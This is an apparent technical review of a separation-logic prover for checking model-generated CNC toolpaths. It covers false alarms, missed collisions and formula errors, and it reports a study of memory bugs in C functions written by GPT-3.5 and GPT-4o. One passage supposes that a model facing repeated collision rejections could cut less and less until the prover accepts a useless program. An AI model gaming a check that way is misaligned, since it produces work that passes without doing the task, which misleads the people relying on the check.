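Proofs of two programs can also be joined to show that the programs are safe in sequence, if the postcondition of the first implies the precondition of the second. Lee's compiler prevents this by giving each program the postcondition R(end, Tool) * true. That specifies only the tool's position, so it can't be used to prove that the next program's path is clear. Keeping the full map in the postcondition would fix the problem.

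Software can save the same computation without a logic. Markowicz and colleagues build on an earlier method, SPITE, that stores a box around each of a robot's possible motions. When an obstacle moves, the software runs the slow collision check only on motions whose boxes it now overlaps. The frame rule provides a proof that this kind of reuse is sound for any program whose commands behave locally. That proof is useful to someone designing a checker, but it won't change the verdict on a given program.

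Variables would be a much stronger reason to use a logic. A simulator needs to know where the clamp is, but a proof can leave its position as an unknown x and show that the first two lines are safe for a two-cell clamp starting at any x from 7 upwards. Lee criticises simulation for lacking symbolic proofs, yet Lee's parser removes every variable before the proof begins, to reduce computation.

### How hard are the formulas to decide?

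Much of a prover's work is deciding entailment, which is whether one formula is true in every state where another is true. Cook, Haase and colleagues studied this problem for formulas about pointers and linked lists in *Tractable Reasoning in a Fragment of Separation Logic* (2011). Entailment can be hard to decide because a formula can leave open which variables are equal. Suppose one list runs from x to y, a separate list runs from x to z, and y and z differ. Both lists can't start with a cell at x, so one must be empty. That means either x = y or x = z, but the formula doesn't determine which. An earlier tool, Smallfoot, could end up trying exponentially many proofs. Cook and colleagues turned the formulas into graphs and compared those in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length.

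Arithmetic on addresses removes that advantage. Brotherston and Kanovich (2018), in *On the Complexity of Pointer Arithmetic in Separation Logic (an extended version)*, allowed only simple constraints such as "x is at most y + 3". Even then, deciding whether any heap satisfies a formula is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and deciding entailment is at least as hard.

The proof uses a formula to encode the puzzle of giving each point in a network one of three colours so that no two linked points match. Each point's colour becomes an unknown number, and each link becomes two claims on cells whose addresses depend on the colours at its ends. If the colours match, both claims are on the same cell and the star makes the formula false. A heap can therefore satisfy the formula only if the puzzle has a solution.

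None of this applies once every address is a known number. Brotherston and Kanovich show that a heap satisfies one of their formulas exactly when the arithmetic constraints hold and all the claimed addresses are distinct. A program can check known addresses for duplicates by marking each claimed cell in a table and stopping if it reaches one that is already marked. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells.

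So Lee is right that the check is tractable, but the cited result by Cook and colleagues doesn't establish this. It concerns formulas with variables, in a version of the logic where a claim stays true when memory grows, whereas Lee's claims are exact. Lists of known cells are easier to check than anything in either paper.

Removing all the variables may also be unnecessary. The hardness result depends on having many unknown addresses that constrain one another. A solver could probably handle a machining job with one or two adjustable clamps, because it has few unknowns.

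### How many cells?

When the numbers are known, each comparison takes little compute, but the check needs a great many of them. A one-metre cube divided into 0.1 mm cells has 10,000 cells along each edge, or 10¹² in total. Each cell needs two bits to record one of four possible states, so the map takes up 250 gigabytes. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by eight.

*A Cyber-Physical Machine Tool Framework with a Real-Time Machining Process Digital Twin* (Chakal, Kaarlela and colleagues, 2026) describes a small milling machine, the Haas Mini Mill. Its axes travel 406, 356 and 381 mm, and it positions its tool to within 0.01 mm.

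| Workspace | Cell width | Cells | Memory at two bits per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-metre cube | 1 mm | 10⁹ | 250 MB |
| One-metre cube | 0.1 mm | 10¹² | 250 GB |
| Haas Mini Mill | 0.1 mm | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 14 GB |
| Haas Mini Mill | 0.01 mm | 5.5 × 10¹³ | 14 TB |

Lee intends each cell to match the machine's smallest physical resolution, which for this mill would mean something like the last row.

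Chakal and colleagues' own model is far coarser. It represents only the workpiece, a block of 125 by 175 by 50 mm, with 2.3 million cells about 0.78 mm wide. In one test with eight times as many cells, the display slowed from 39 frames a second to 2.3. Redrawing the surface took most of that time, and a prover wouldn't have to do that, but even this larger grid was tiny compared with any in the table.

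Storing the map more compactly would help a lot. *Hybrid Voxel Formats for Efficient Ray Tracing* (2024) describes sparse octrees, which repeatedly divide space into eight smaller blocks and skip the empty ones. Lee's map can't skip free space, because the tool needs to own the cells it enters, but a similar tree could store one label for a whole block of air or stock. Moves also need a compact form. A rapid move of 100 mm along all three axes covers a box of about a billion cells at 0.1 mm, but six numbers can describe the box.

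### Two tools and a shared zone

Lee's hand-off rule lets two tools take turns in a shared zone, under the invariant that the zone is Empty whenever neither tool holds it. The zone's cells start outside both tools' parts of the heap. When tool A reaches a block marked "with zone do C", the proof adds the cells to A's part until C ends. Tool B can't own them until then, so no valid proof allows B to enter.

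Here the logic adds something to a plain intersection test. That test would compare everywhere tool A goes with everywhere tool B goes, and report a conflict in the zone because both tools visit it. The hand-off rule accepts the pair, and a prover can check each program separately without considering the possible timings. Lee writes that B will halt if it tries to enter while A holds the zone, but that guarantee depends on a real lock in the controller to stop the motor.

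As the previous section explained, this invariant fails if A leaves a workpiece behind, which is the whole purpose of a hand-off. Concurrent separation logic already has a solution. Its blocks can carry a condition, as in "with zone when full do C", and although Lee uses the standard name "conditional critical regions", Lee's version leaves the condition out. Suppose that the controller keeps a flag called "full". The invariant could then be:

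> Either full is false and every cell in the zone is Empty, or full is true, the part's cells are Stock, and the rest are Empty.

Tool A enters when `full` is false, puts the part down and sets `full` to true. Tool B enters when `full` is true, takes the part away and sets `full` to false. Both tools leave the invariant true. To support this, Lee's prover would need to add variables and a basic move that can put stock into a cell.

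The commercial program Vericut can already simulate a lathe passing a workpiece from one spindle to another, including the moment when a cut divides the stock into two pieces. Such a simulation follows one synchronised run, whereas the hand-off rule, once repaired, would cover every order in which the tools might reach the zone.

### Safe moves that fail

The prover rejects some safe programs because it checks sets of cells that are deliberately larger than the objects they represent, so two sets can overlap without the objects colliding. Lee's own safe example, as written, fails for this reason. Lee describes the prover's output as "absolute, zero-false-positive spatial feedback", which is correct in the narrow sense that any two sets it reports as overlapping do overlap.

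That example begins with a rapid move from cell 0 to cell 3. Before the move, the compiled program runs this command:

> assert R({0}, Tool) * R({1, 2, 3}, Empty)

Lee defines these claims as exact, so the formula is true only of a heap that contains cells 0 to 3 and nothing else. The workspace has eleven cells, so the formula is false, the command faults, and the prover rejects a harmless first line. In the commentary on the example, Lee checks only that cells 1 to 3 are free, which is clearly the intended meaning. Adding "* true" to the assertion, which the frame rule requires anyway, would allow for the other seven cells.

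The box around a rapid move causes a more lasting problem. Suppose a tool one cell wide goes from (0, 0) to (10, 4) on a machine whose two axes have the same top speed. It moves diagonally to (4, 4) and then straight to (10, 4), passing through 11 of the box's 55 cells. A clamp at (8, 1) is three rows away from the tool's path, but the check rejects the move because the clamp is inside the box.

Using the box makes sense when the path is unknown. A program can avoid the problem by moving one axis at a time, because each box is then no wider than the path. In this example, the tool would move 4 cells along one axis and then 10 along the other, instead of covering both distances at once, so the move would take about 40% longer.

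Padding makes the prover reject more safe moves. Lee's padding is a cube, so it reaches further at the corners than at the faces. With a margin of 2 cells, a corner is 2√3, or about 3.5, cells from the centre, so the prover can reject a diagonal gap of 3 cells even though the machine never strays by more than 2. Rounding has a similar but smaller effect. If the tool's edge is at 8.3 and the clamp begins at 8.6, both occupy part of cell 8, so the prover reports a collision although they don't touch.

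For some jobs, the check rejects every correct program. If a part needs a cut 1 mm from a clamp and the padding is 2 mm, any program that makes the cut fails, however accurate the machine is.

The logic also rejects some safe moves by two tools because it doesn't track time. Suppose tool A passes through cell 5 in its first second and tool B passes through it a minute later. The parallel rule needs a heap that satisfies both preconditions joined by a star, but both include cell 5, so the proof fails. Lee writes that the precondition fails if the swept volumes "intersect in time and space", but nothing in the formula represents time. Declaring cell 5 a hand-off zone would allow the proof to succeed, provided someone foresees the need and the controller makes the tools take turns. The same problem arises in rapid moves on a five-axis machine when the tool and the turning workpiece use a cell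 at different moments. The hand-off rule doesn't help there because both motions belong to one command.

Markowicz and colleagues account for timing by dividing each robot's path into intervals, putting a box around the motion in each, and comparing only boxes whose intervals overlap in time. The robots are safe for that period if the boxes are disjoint; otherwise the result is "inconclusive" and a slower, more precise checker takes over. With sixteen mobile robots at a crossing, the boxes settled 95% of the comparisons, and the best version ran the scan about seven times as fast as the precise checker alone. With four robot arms around a cage, the boxes left 39% unsettled. Some of those were real conflicts, but Lee's prover has no second stage and would reject a program over any overlap, whether or not the robots would collide.

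Murtezaoglu points out that a false alarm during cutting stops the machine abruptly, which leaves marks on the workpiece, and that operators may switch off a system that stops the machine too often. Accounting for removed material was critical to telling real collisions from false ones. Lee's map also accounts for it, so a tool can make a rapid move back through a slot it has already cut. Murtezaoglu reports that ModuleWorks eventually eliminated false alarms, after several person-years of work and hundreds of technical problems.

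Vericut lets users set up "near-miss zones" around a machine's parts so it can report close calls as well as collisions. With Lee's padding, the model receives the same message whether the tool would hit the clamp or pass 1 mm from it. Lee's prover could distinguish the two cases by checking each failed move again without padding. If the second check succeeded, a machinist could decide whether the gap was wide enough.

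## Which unsafe toolpaths does the check approve?

A false alarm wastes a machinist's time, but a missed hazard can break a cutter or wreck a spindle. Lee's prover can miss a hazard when the map is wrong about what a cell contains. For example, it can approve a toolpath that hits a clamp because the map doesn't show the clamp in the tool's path. It can also miss hazards that don't depend on which cells are occupied, such as a spindle that isn't turning.

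Some errors in the map come from Lee's own formulas, including the three below, which Lee's papers don't discuss. The small examples apply the published rules to cases not in the papers, so they show what the rules permit, not what has happened on a machine.

### Cells missing from a slanted cut

For straight cutting moves, Lee's first paper cites Bresenham's line algorithm, which was designed for drawing lines on a plotter. When a line runs more across than up, the algorithm picks the cell in each column whose centre is nearest the line. This looks right on a screen, but the line often passes through two cells in the same column, so the algorithm misses one of them.

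A straight cut from the centre of cell (0, 0) to the centre of cell (5, 2) rises 0.4 of a cell per column, and the algorithm lists (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 2). But the line leaves (1, 0) through its top edge just before the column ends, so it clips the corner of (1, 1) before reaching (2, 1). It also clips (4, 1) between (3, 1) and (4, 2). If part of a clamp is in (1, 1), the prover finds no overlap and approves the cut.

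A wider tool has the same problem at its edges. With a tool two cells wide in each direction, the swept volume has no gaps in the middle, but it is missing cells (1, 2) and (5, 1). Rapid moves don't have this problem, because the parser assigns them the whole box between the endpoints.

Rounding can make the parser miss cells the tool touches, even when the tool moves along a single axis. Suppose the left edge of a tool two cells wide is at 3.5. The tool spans 3.5 to 5.5 and touches cells 3, 4 and 5. The parser rounds 3.5 down to 3, counts two cells from there and lists only 3 and 4.

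These errors are small. The slanted line strays less than half a cell outside the listed cells, and rounding loses less than one cell, which is under 0.1 mm on Lee's finer grid. One cell of padding covers either error, but that cell can't also cover the machine's own inaccuracy. If the machine can stray by two cells, the padding has to be at least three cells.

Lee's two papers also appear to define padding differently. The second includes every offset up to and including the margin ε, while the first appears to include only offsets smaller than ε. Under that definition, a margin of 1 includes only the offset 0, so it adds no padding and the gaps stay open. Replacing < with ≤ in the first paper's definition fixes this, but anyone who programmed the parser from that paper as written would get one cell less padding than they asked for.

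The parser also has to determine which cells a clamp fills, and Lee doesn't say how. A common shortcut marks a cell only if its centre is inside the object. On a 1 mm grid, a plate 0.5 mm thick can fit between two layers of centres and leave every cell unmarked. The safe choice is to mark every cell the object touches.

### Metal that disappears from the map

Padding the tool's footprint makes the check stricter about clamps, but it also makes the map show some metal as removed when it is still there. In Lee's cutting rule, the prover compares the padded footprint with the fixtures and then removes that same footprint from the stock, while the real tool removes only the metal it touches.

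Suppose a tool one cell wide makes two cuts all the way across a large block, along rows 0 and 3, with one cell of padding on each side. The first cut clears rows −1 to 1 in the map and the second clears rows 2 to 4, but the tool removes only rows 0 and 3 from the block itself. As before, S is Stock and a dot is Empty.

| Row | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the block | S | · | S | S | · | S |
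| In the map | · | · | · | · | · | · |

The tool then returns to open air beside the block and makes a rapid move across it along row 1. With padding, the move requires rows 0 to 2 to be Empty. The map marks them all as Empty, so the prover approves the move, and the tool runs at full speed into a solid wall two cells thick.

The mistake does less harm after a single straight cut. The map removes an extra cell on each side of the slot, but a later rapid move also needs an extra cell on each side, so the two margins cancel. The tool can return through the slot but can't go into the walls. When two cuts run close together, however, their margins meet and the wall between them disappears from the map. This can happen to any wall up to twice as thick as the margin. Lee's example margin is 2 mm, so a 4 mm wall could disappear, and machined parts often have walls and ribs that thin.

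The repair is to overstate obstacles and understate removal. The parser should compute two sets of cells for each cut:

- **The outer set** contains every cell that the tool might touch. The prover compares it with the fixtures.
- **The inner set** contains only cells that the tool is certain to clear. The prover removes these from the stock and leaves the rest.

A 10 mm cutter that may stray up to 2 mm to either side could touch a strip 14 mm wide, but it is certain to clear only the middle 6 mm. The map should keep the rest of the strip as Stock, along with any cells that the cutter's round edge only partly clears.

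This fix needs no new logic, but it creates false alarms. After the cut, the map shows a slot 6 mm wide, and a rapid move needs 14 mm, so the prover rejects a rapid move out of the slot the tool has just cut. The program would have to back the tool out with a slower cutting move. A smaller margin for stock than for clamps would reduce the false alarms, if the machine is accurate enough to justify it.

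### A five-axis rule that makes every later move provable

Lee's cutting rule for machines with a turning table has a more serious mistake. Its postcondition lists the cells that should be Empty after the move, including all the cells that were free before, the cells the tool and the stock have left, and the overlap between their swept volumes.

The rule's precondition requires any new cell the tool enters to have been free already or to be in that overlap. Both groups are on the Empty list after the move, and the rule never removes the tool's final cells from it. So if the tool ends the move in even one new cell, the postcondition marks that cell as both Tool and Empty, which no heap can satisfy. This error affects almost every five-axis cut, whereas the similar one in Lee's ordinary cutting rule matters only when a cut ends in air.

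In an example with three cells in a row, the tool starts in cell 0, cell 1 is free, cell 2 is stock, and the table stays still. The tool then cuts to cell 2. The postcondition marks cell 2 as Tool because the tool is there, as Stock because the rule never reduces the stock, and as Empty because the overlap is on the Empty list.

The next line of the program starts from that false claim, and a false precondition makes every triple valid. A prover that reasons only from the formulas could therefore approve a rapid move through a clamp. The rule for rapid moves has a separate opening condition that compares the tool's path with the fixtures, and software that keeps its own list of fixtures for that comparison will still catch the clamp. A more general safeguard is to check after every line that no cell appears twice in the postcondition, which takes little computation.

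Taking the tool's final cells off the Empty list removes one contradiction. The problem with the stock is harder to fix because the rule ignores timing. Suppose the tool starts at (10, 0, 0) and rises 20 cells while the table makes a quarter turn, carrying a piece of stock from (0, −10, 0) to (10, 0, 0). When the stock arrives, the tool is far above it and cuts nothing. But both swept volumes include (10, 0, 0), so the rule puts that cell on the Empty list.

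If a programmer removed the contradiction by subtracting the overlap from the stock, the map would omit metal that is still on the table. The prover would then approve a rapid move back down to (10, 0, 0), and the tool would hit that metal.

A correct version would compute the cut in coordinates that rotate with the workpiece. In those coordinates the stock is still and the tool moves around it, so the parser can work out which metal the tool reached. It can then place the remaining stock in its final position. The parser would have to do more geometry, but the logic would stay the same.

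### Clamps that aren't in the file

Even if all of these formulas were corrected, the map could be no more accurate than the description of the workshop used to make it. Lee's example of a clamp is a cylinder in the test file from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In Lee's sample prompt, the limits for two clamps are supposed to come from the same extraction.

Nothing on NIST's own pages suggests that the file contains a clamp. According to NIST's *MBE PMI Validation and Conformance Testing Project*, the file belongs to a set for testing how well design software handles tolerances and other annotations, and each case in its series uses one of five part shapes. Cheney and Fischer (2015) call these shapes "discrete-part geometry models" in *Measuring the PMI Modeling Capability in CAD Systems*. NIST's *Download Free CAD Models, STEP Files, and Test Results* mentions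 that cases 2 and 4 fit together in an assembly, but Lee's file is case 1, which has no such partner.

The cylinders are almost certainly features of the part itself. Test data for the same NIST model in OpenCASCADE, the geometry library that Lee uses, lists toleranced diameters of 20, 25 and 35. Two of the cylinders in Lee's output have a radius of 10, which matches the diameter of 20. Designers put tolerances on the part they want made, not on the clamps that will hold it. The match isn't certain, because the data doesn't include positions. Lee's main example has a radius of 20, which matches none of the listed diameters, but it comes from the same model of a single part.

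So a map built from this file would include a nonexistent clamp and omit all the real ones. The invented clamp would cause false alarms, especially if the cylinder is really a hole the tool is supposed to enter. The missing clamps are much more dangerous. Lee's first paper calculates free space by subtracting the stock and the fixtures from the workspace, so anything absent from the file becomes Empty, and the prover approves full-speed moves through it.

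The check could miss the raw block in the same way, because the NIST file describes the finished part. If the parser marked only the finished part as Stock, the metal that the job has to remove would count as free air. The prover could then approve the first rapid move towards the part even if it hit the outside of the block.

Adding the clamps to the file wouldn't be enough, because Lee's script gives no positions for flat surfaces. A better pipeline would extract the full geometry and load the finished part, the raw block and the fixtures from separate labelled files. It would also treat a cell as blocked until a source shows it is free, so that a missing file leads to a rejected toolpath instead of a crash. Neither change helps if someone moves a clamp after the files are complete. A person, a camera or a touch probe would have to check the real machine against the map before the program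 runs.

### Settings that change where X6 is

The meaning of a G-code coordinate depends on the machine's settings. A program can give positions in millimetres or inches. It can measure them from a fixed origin or from the tool's current position, and a work offset moves the origin to match the position of the workpiece. Many of these settings are modal, so they stay in force until another command changes them, and sometimes they carry over into the next program.

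The prover has already approved the first two lines of the clamp example, G00 X3 and G01 X6. The stock is in cells 4 to 6 and the clamp in cells 8 and 9. If each cell is 1 mm wide, the same two lines have these effects under different settings:

| Machine setting | G00 X3 | G01 X6 |
|---|---|---|
| As the proof assumes | Stops at 3 | Cuts cells 4 to 6 |
| Positions relative to the tool (G91) | Stops at 3 | Heads for 9 and hits the clamp at 8 |
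| Work offset 2 mm too large | Heads for 5 and hits the stock at rapid speed | – |
| Inches (G20) | Heads for 76.2 and hits the stock at rapid speed | – |

A wrong tool length can cause a similar vertical crash. Controllers use a table of tool lengths to work out where the tip is. If the entry is 20 mm shorter than the tool in the spindle, the tip runs 20 mm deeper than programmed.

The order in which a controller executes the codes on a line also matters. Tormach, a maker of small machine tools, lists this order in its *G Code Formatting Reference*. The controller sets the units, work offset and distance mode, and turns the spindle on or off, before it moves the tool, wherever those codes appear in the line. Given "G01 X6 M05", it stops the spindle before moving to X6, even though the stop code, M05, is written last. The machine then pushes a stationary cutter into the metal.

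The controller may also change the path. The code table for LinuxCNC, an open-source machine controller, lists commands for cutter compensation, which shifts the path sideways to allow for the cutter's radius, and path blending, which rounds off corners so the tool can keep moving. If the parser ignored these commands, the check would apply to a path the tool doesn't follow.

Most of this is easy to fix. The parser can track the settings, apply them in the controller's order and reject any program that moves the tool before stating its units and distance mode. The work offset and tool length are usually stored in the controller instead of the program, so the parser can't detect a wrong value from the program alone. The proof could list the values it assumes in its precondition, and the controller could compare them with its own tables before starting. A probe could then check that the tables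 match the real tool and workpiece.

### Arcs, drilling cycles and loops

Lee's formal language has rules for two kinds of motion, G00 and G01, but the model that is supposed to write the programs uses more. The system built by Abdelaal and colleagues recognises G02, a circular move, and their test jobs include circles and drilled holes. Programmers can make circles out of many short straight lines, but there is no reason to expect a model trained on ordinary G-code to do so every time.

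The result depends on how the parser handles an arc command it doesn't support. Rejecting the program would be safe, but skipping the command would be unsafe because the tool would still make the move. Treating the arc as a straight line between its endpoints might be the worst choice, because the move would appear to have been checked. A half circle 40 mm across bulges 20 mm away from that line. A full circle starts and ends at the same point, so the line would have no length and the prover would check only the cells around the starting position.

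A single line with a canned drilling cycle such as G81 moves the tool to a position, drills down and brings the tool back up. The cycle stays active, so the next line can be just "X40", which drills another hole at X = 40. If the parser treats that line as a plain sideways move, it misses the drilling.

Two other codes in the LinuxCNC table, G98 and G99, set how far the tool rises between holes. With the lower setting, the tool may move between holes below the top of a clamp. Abdelaal and colleagues check for sideways moves below a safe height. Their check could catch this move, but only if their checker also expands the cycle into separate moves.

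Handling arcs and canned cycles requires more work in the parser but no new theory. Lee's parser already has to trace arcs when a table turns the workpiece, and it could trace the tool's arcs the same way. It could also expand each drilling cycle into its moves. The check should reject anything the parser can't expand.

LinuxCNC's table also includes subroutines and "while" loops, and loops can be harder to check. If a loop always runs ten times, the parser can write out all ten passes. But if a program keeps cutting until a probe measures the workpiece at the right size, the number of passes isn't known in advance. The proof would then need a claim that stays true after every pass, with the tool's position as a variable. Ordinary program logics, including separation logic, routinely handle such loops, but Lee's prover can't because it works without variables.

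### Ruined parts and the wrong end of the tool

Even with a correct map and a complete parser, the check would approve toolpaths that ruin the workpiece. The map doesn't mark the metal that should remain at the end, so the check lets a cutting move remove any of it.

The check also approves a program that cuts nothing. The path comparison that Abdelaal and colleagues use ignores height, so a program tracing the right outline 10 mm above the block would pass both that comparison and Lee's prover. Lee presents the new loop as a way to avoid relying on the comparison, but without it nothing would check the shape of the part. The model could then respond to repeated collision messages by cutting less and less until the prover accepted the program. Weak contracts cause the same kind of problem in software.

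A fifth state, Part, would catch the worst mistakes. The parser would mark the cells of the finished part, and the check would reject any cutting move that enters them. This check has to use the tool's path without padding, because a finishing cut runs along the surface of the part and a padded path would always overlap it. A final check could require that no Stock is left outside the part, which would catch the program that only cuts air.

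The check would still approve toolpaths with small errors. In the test data that Debian distributes, one feature of the NIST model has a diameter of 20, which may be up to 0.10 smaller or 0.05 larger. If those figures are in millimetres, the permitted range is 0.15 mm, the width of one and a half of Lee's finer cells. The map can show that the tool has cut a hole in the wrong place, but not that the hole is slightly too wide. Detecting a slightly wide hole would take exact geometry or much smaller cells near the surface.

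The tool's description also needs to include the holder, which is usually much wider than the cutter. Lee's prompt gives only the tool's radius and length. Suppose a cutter with a radius of 5 mm extends 30 mm from a holder with a radius of 20 mm, and the program cuts a slot 10 mm wide and 40 mm deep. The cutter fits, but the holder has to go 10 mm into solid metal. The prover approves the program because the holder isn't on the map.

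Adding the holder to the tool's cells would prevent collisions with clamps but not with stock. The cutting rule lets every Tool cell pass through stock, so the proof would treat the holder as if it could cut. The holder needs its own state and a rule that it may enter only free air, even during a cutting move. This extension is easy once someone supplies the holder's dimensions.

### Spindle, feed and force

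The cutting rule doesn't require the spindle to be turning. If the program leaves out M03, the command that starts the spindle, every G01 move into the stock still gets a proof. The rule would catch this if it had a variable for the spindle's state and required the spindle to be turning in the right direction whenever the tool enters stock. Abdelaal and colleagues already track the commands that start the spindle and the feed.

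The check can only partly judge whether a feed rate is safe. The prover could reject any cut above a fixed feed rate, but the safe rate depends on the metal, the cutter and the depth of the cut. The map can help a little because it shows how much stock each move removes. A cut 10 mm wide and 5 mm deep at 1,000 mm a minute removes 50 cubic centimetres a minute, and the software could compare that figure with the cutter's limit.

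The volume of metal removed would be a rough test of cutting force, because the same volume can produce very different forces depending on the cutter's shape, its sharpness and the number of teeth in contact. Predicting those forces takes a model of cutting mechanics, and separation logic can't replace one.

The collision proof depends on those forces too. Lee's padding is supposed to cover the bending of the tool, but the tool bends more under a heavier load, so padding that is large enough for a light cut may be too small for a heavy one. A large enough force can also make the workpiece slip in its clamps, and the map then shows it in the wrong place for every later move.

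Metal can also move when a cut separates the block into two pieces. The map leaves both where they were, but in the machine the unclamped piece may fall or catch on the cutter. The software could detect this by searching outward from the cells next to a clamp, through neighbouring Stock cells, to find everything still attached. Any Stock it doesn't reach is loose, and the program should stop or provide some other support before making that cut. Predicting where the loose piece will go would require a physical simulation.

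## Which faults does the check catch in ordinary code written by models?

A C program leaves less room for error about where things are than a map of a workshop, which can show a clamp in the wrong place. The program creates its own heap through calls to malloc and free, so a verifier can follow every change from the code. Separation logic was made for this setting, and there are experiments on it to report.

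### One function and its faults

This C function removes the second node of a linked list. A language model asked for such a function would write something very similar.

```c
struct node { int value; struct node *next; };

void drop_second(struct node *a) {
    struct node *b = a->next;
    a->next = b->next;
    free(b);
}
```

Write a ↦ (v, b) for a node at address a that holds the value v and the address b. The contract is:

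> {a ↦ (v, b) * b ↦ (w, c)} drop_second(a) {a ↦ (v, c)}

The proof goes through the code line by line. The first line reads node a, which the precondition provides. The second reads node b and changes node a, which leaves a ↦ (v, c) * b ↦ (w, c). Freeing b gives up the claim on b, and what remains is the postcondition. Three small changes to the code each make the proof fail:

| Fault | Change to the code | Claims at that point | Why the proof fails |
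|---|---|---|---|
| Use after free | Free b before reading b->next | a ↦ (v, b) | Reading b->next needs a claim on b |
| Double free | Free b twice | a ↦ (v, c) | The second free needs a claim on b |
| Leak | Never free b | a ↦ (v, c) * b ↦ (w, c) | The postcondition has no place for b |

The contract requires a second node. If the function should work on any list with at least one node, the precondition becomes a ↦ (v, b) * list(b), where list(b) means that b is either null or a node followed by another list. The prover has to handle both cases, and the proof fails when b is null because there is no node from which to read b->next. Returning early in that case fixes the proof. The code passes unchanged under the original contract, but every caller then has to prove that its list has a second node.

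When two names refer to one cell, the proof often fails at a function call. *LLM-Assisted Synthesis of High-Assurance C Programs* (Mukherjee, Lu and Delaware, 2024) uses the example of append(h1, h2), which joins two lists and has the precondition list(h1) * list(h2). If a program calls append(h, h) on a list that isn't empty, the call links the last node back to the first without any memory fault, but a later function that frees the list will return to a node it has already freed. The proof fails at the call to append because the caller has one list and the precondition requires two separate ones.

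The check catches data races in the same way. If two threads call drop_second(a) at once, both may read the same b and free it. The parallel rule requires two copies of the precondition joined by a star, but the program has only one node a, so the proof fails.

### Array bounds, leaks and shared reading

To catch out-of-bounds writes, the prover needs a claim about the whole array. For an array of n cells, it joins n single-cell claims with stars: buf ↦ – * (buf + 1) ↦ – * … * (buf + n − 1) ↦ –. Before the program writes to buf[i], the prover must show that i is at least 0 and less than n, so it needs a solver for arithmetic. If a loop runs one step too far, the check fails at buf[n] because the claim doesn't include that cell.

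The arithmetic also has to match the machine's. *Broken by Default* (2026), a study of code from seven models, found this line, or one like it, in the output of all seven:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

On a machine with 32-bit sizes and 4-byte integers, if n is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4, which wraps round to 4. malloc then returns room for one integer, while the program needs room for more than a billion. A verifier that treats n as an ordinary whole number would approve the writes that follow. On a machine with 64-bit sizes, the same line is safe from this overflow for any positive 32-bit n.

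Catching leaks requires exact claims, since a prover using partial claims could discard the claim on b. Even exact claims catch only memory that the program can no longer reach. If a cache grows until the machine runs out of memory, the proof still succeeds because the postcondition describes the cache.

Threads that read the same memory at the same time need fractional permissions to pass the check. If two threads only add up the values in a list, each can hold half the permission for every node, and the pair then satisfies the parallel rule.

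CN, a contract language for C, has the repeated star but can't yet handle concurrent programs. In *Code-Specify-Test-Debug-Prove*, Aamer, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) applied it to a memory allocator in pKVM, Google's software for isolating virtual machines on Android. The allocator and the code it depends on come to 913 lines, all written by people. The team first turned the contracts into run-time checks, which exposed four bugs in the production code and many in the contracts. They then proved the allocator correct. The earlier testing made the proof much easier, because a failed proof doesn't show whether the code or the contract is wrong.

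### Proving that a bug exists

A failed proof may point to a real bug, or the prover may lack a fact that the programmer never wrote down. This ambiguity is a serious problem in a large codebase with no contracts. Incorrectness separation logic, which Azalea Raad, Peter O'Hearn and colleagues published in 2020, avoids it by proving that bugs are present.

Its triples are written [p] C [err: q], which means that every state satisfying q can be reached by a run of C that starts in some state satisfying p and ends in a fault. If at least one state satisfies q, the triple proves that the fault can happen. Triples with "ok" in place of "err" describe runs that end normally.

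An ordinary triple must cover every run from the precondition, but its postcondition may include states that never occur, so a verifier can raise false alarms about safe code. An incorrectness triple may leave out runs, but every state in its postcondition must be reachable, so a bug finder can miss real bugs. An ordinary triple is trivially true if its precondition is false, while an incorrectness triple is trivially true if its postcondition is false.

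Incorrectness triples need a new kind of claim for freed memory. In ordinary separation logic, freeing x turns x ↦ v into emp. If an incorrectness triple did the same, the frame rule could add x ↦ w to both sides. No state could satisfy the precondition, because it would contain x twice, but many states could satisfy the postcondition, x ↦ w. None of those states would be reachable, so the triple would be false. The logic for incorrectness triples therefore adds the claim x ↛, meaning "x has been freed". Joining x ↛ and x ↦ w with a star gives a contradiction, which keeps the frame rule sound. A bug finder can also use x ↛ to prove that a program used x after freeing it.

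*Whose fault is it anyway?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a function that stores a number at address x. The analysis produces three triples, which state that the write succeeds if x is allocated, faults if x is null, and faults if x has already been freed. The faults are "latent" because they depend on the caller, and reporting them all would flood the programmer with warnings. A fault becomes "manifest" when the analysis finds a caller that passes a bad address.

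### Functions rewritten by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Lin and colleagues used this logic to study what happens when a model adds code to an existing program. From 19 open-source C projects, including OpenSSL, with about 3 million lines in total, they took 49 functions with a known past memory bug and 53 pointer-handling functions with none. They deleted each function and asked both models to write a replacement five times, given the function's header, a comment describing it and about 100 lines of code on either side.

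That produced 1,020 functions. The researchers looked for bugs by hand and with Pulse, an analyser based on incorrectness separation logic. They didn't check whether the functions worked as intended.

| Original functions | Model | Versions | Compiled | Manifest bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 with a past bug | GPT-3.5 | 245 | 86 | 52 |
| 49 with a past bug | GPT-4o | 245 | 84 | 46 |
| 53 with no known bug | GPT-3.5 | 265 | 211 | 84 |
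| 53 with no known bug | GPT-4o | 265 | 218 | 75 |

The last two rows are more useful. When the original function had no known bug, 40% of GPT-3.5's versions that compiled introduced one, as did 34% of GPT-4o's. For functions with past bugs, Lin and colleagues report that more than half of each model's versions were unsafe, but they count some versions twice, once for repeating the old bug and once for adding a new one. If each version is counted once, GPT-4o's unsafe share is at most about 48%.

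Among the functions with no known bug, two thirds of the faults were leaks and the rest were null accesses. GPT-4o checked pointers for null thoroughly, sometimes unnecessarily. Avoiding leaks is harder because it requires knowledge of the rest of the program. In openNDS, which controls access to public Wi-Fi networks, the model had to write a function that frees a client's record. It freed five of the record's fields and then the record itself, but missed a sixth field, cpi_query, which leaked. The human programmer's original freed only the record, so the generated version leaked less.

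Pulse found this leak but reported it at the end of a different function. To trace such bugs to their source, Lin and colleagues built SILC, which extends the logic with a claim that records which code is responsible for each piece of memory. Under their "dish-washing principle", the code that last touched the memory has to clean it up. Generated code becomes responsible for a cell when it successfully reads, writes or frees it, and remains responsible even if it then calls one of the project's own functions. An operation that faults doesn't change which code is responsible.

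SILC then wraps the call to the generated function. For the leak, the wrapper saves the address in cpi_query, calls the function, then frees the saved address. In another project, the existing code set a pointer to null and passed it to the generated function in the next iteration of a loop. There the wrapper checks the pointer before the call and returns an error if it is null.

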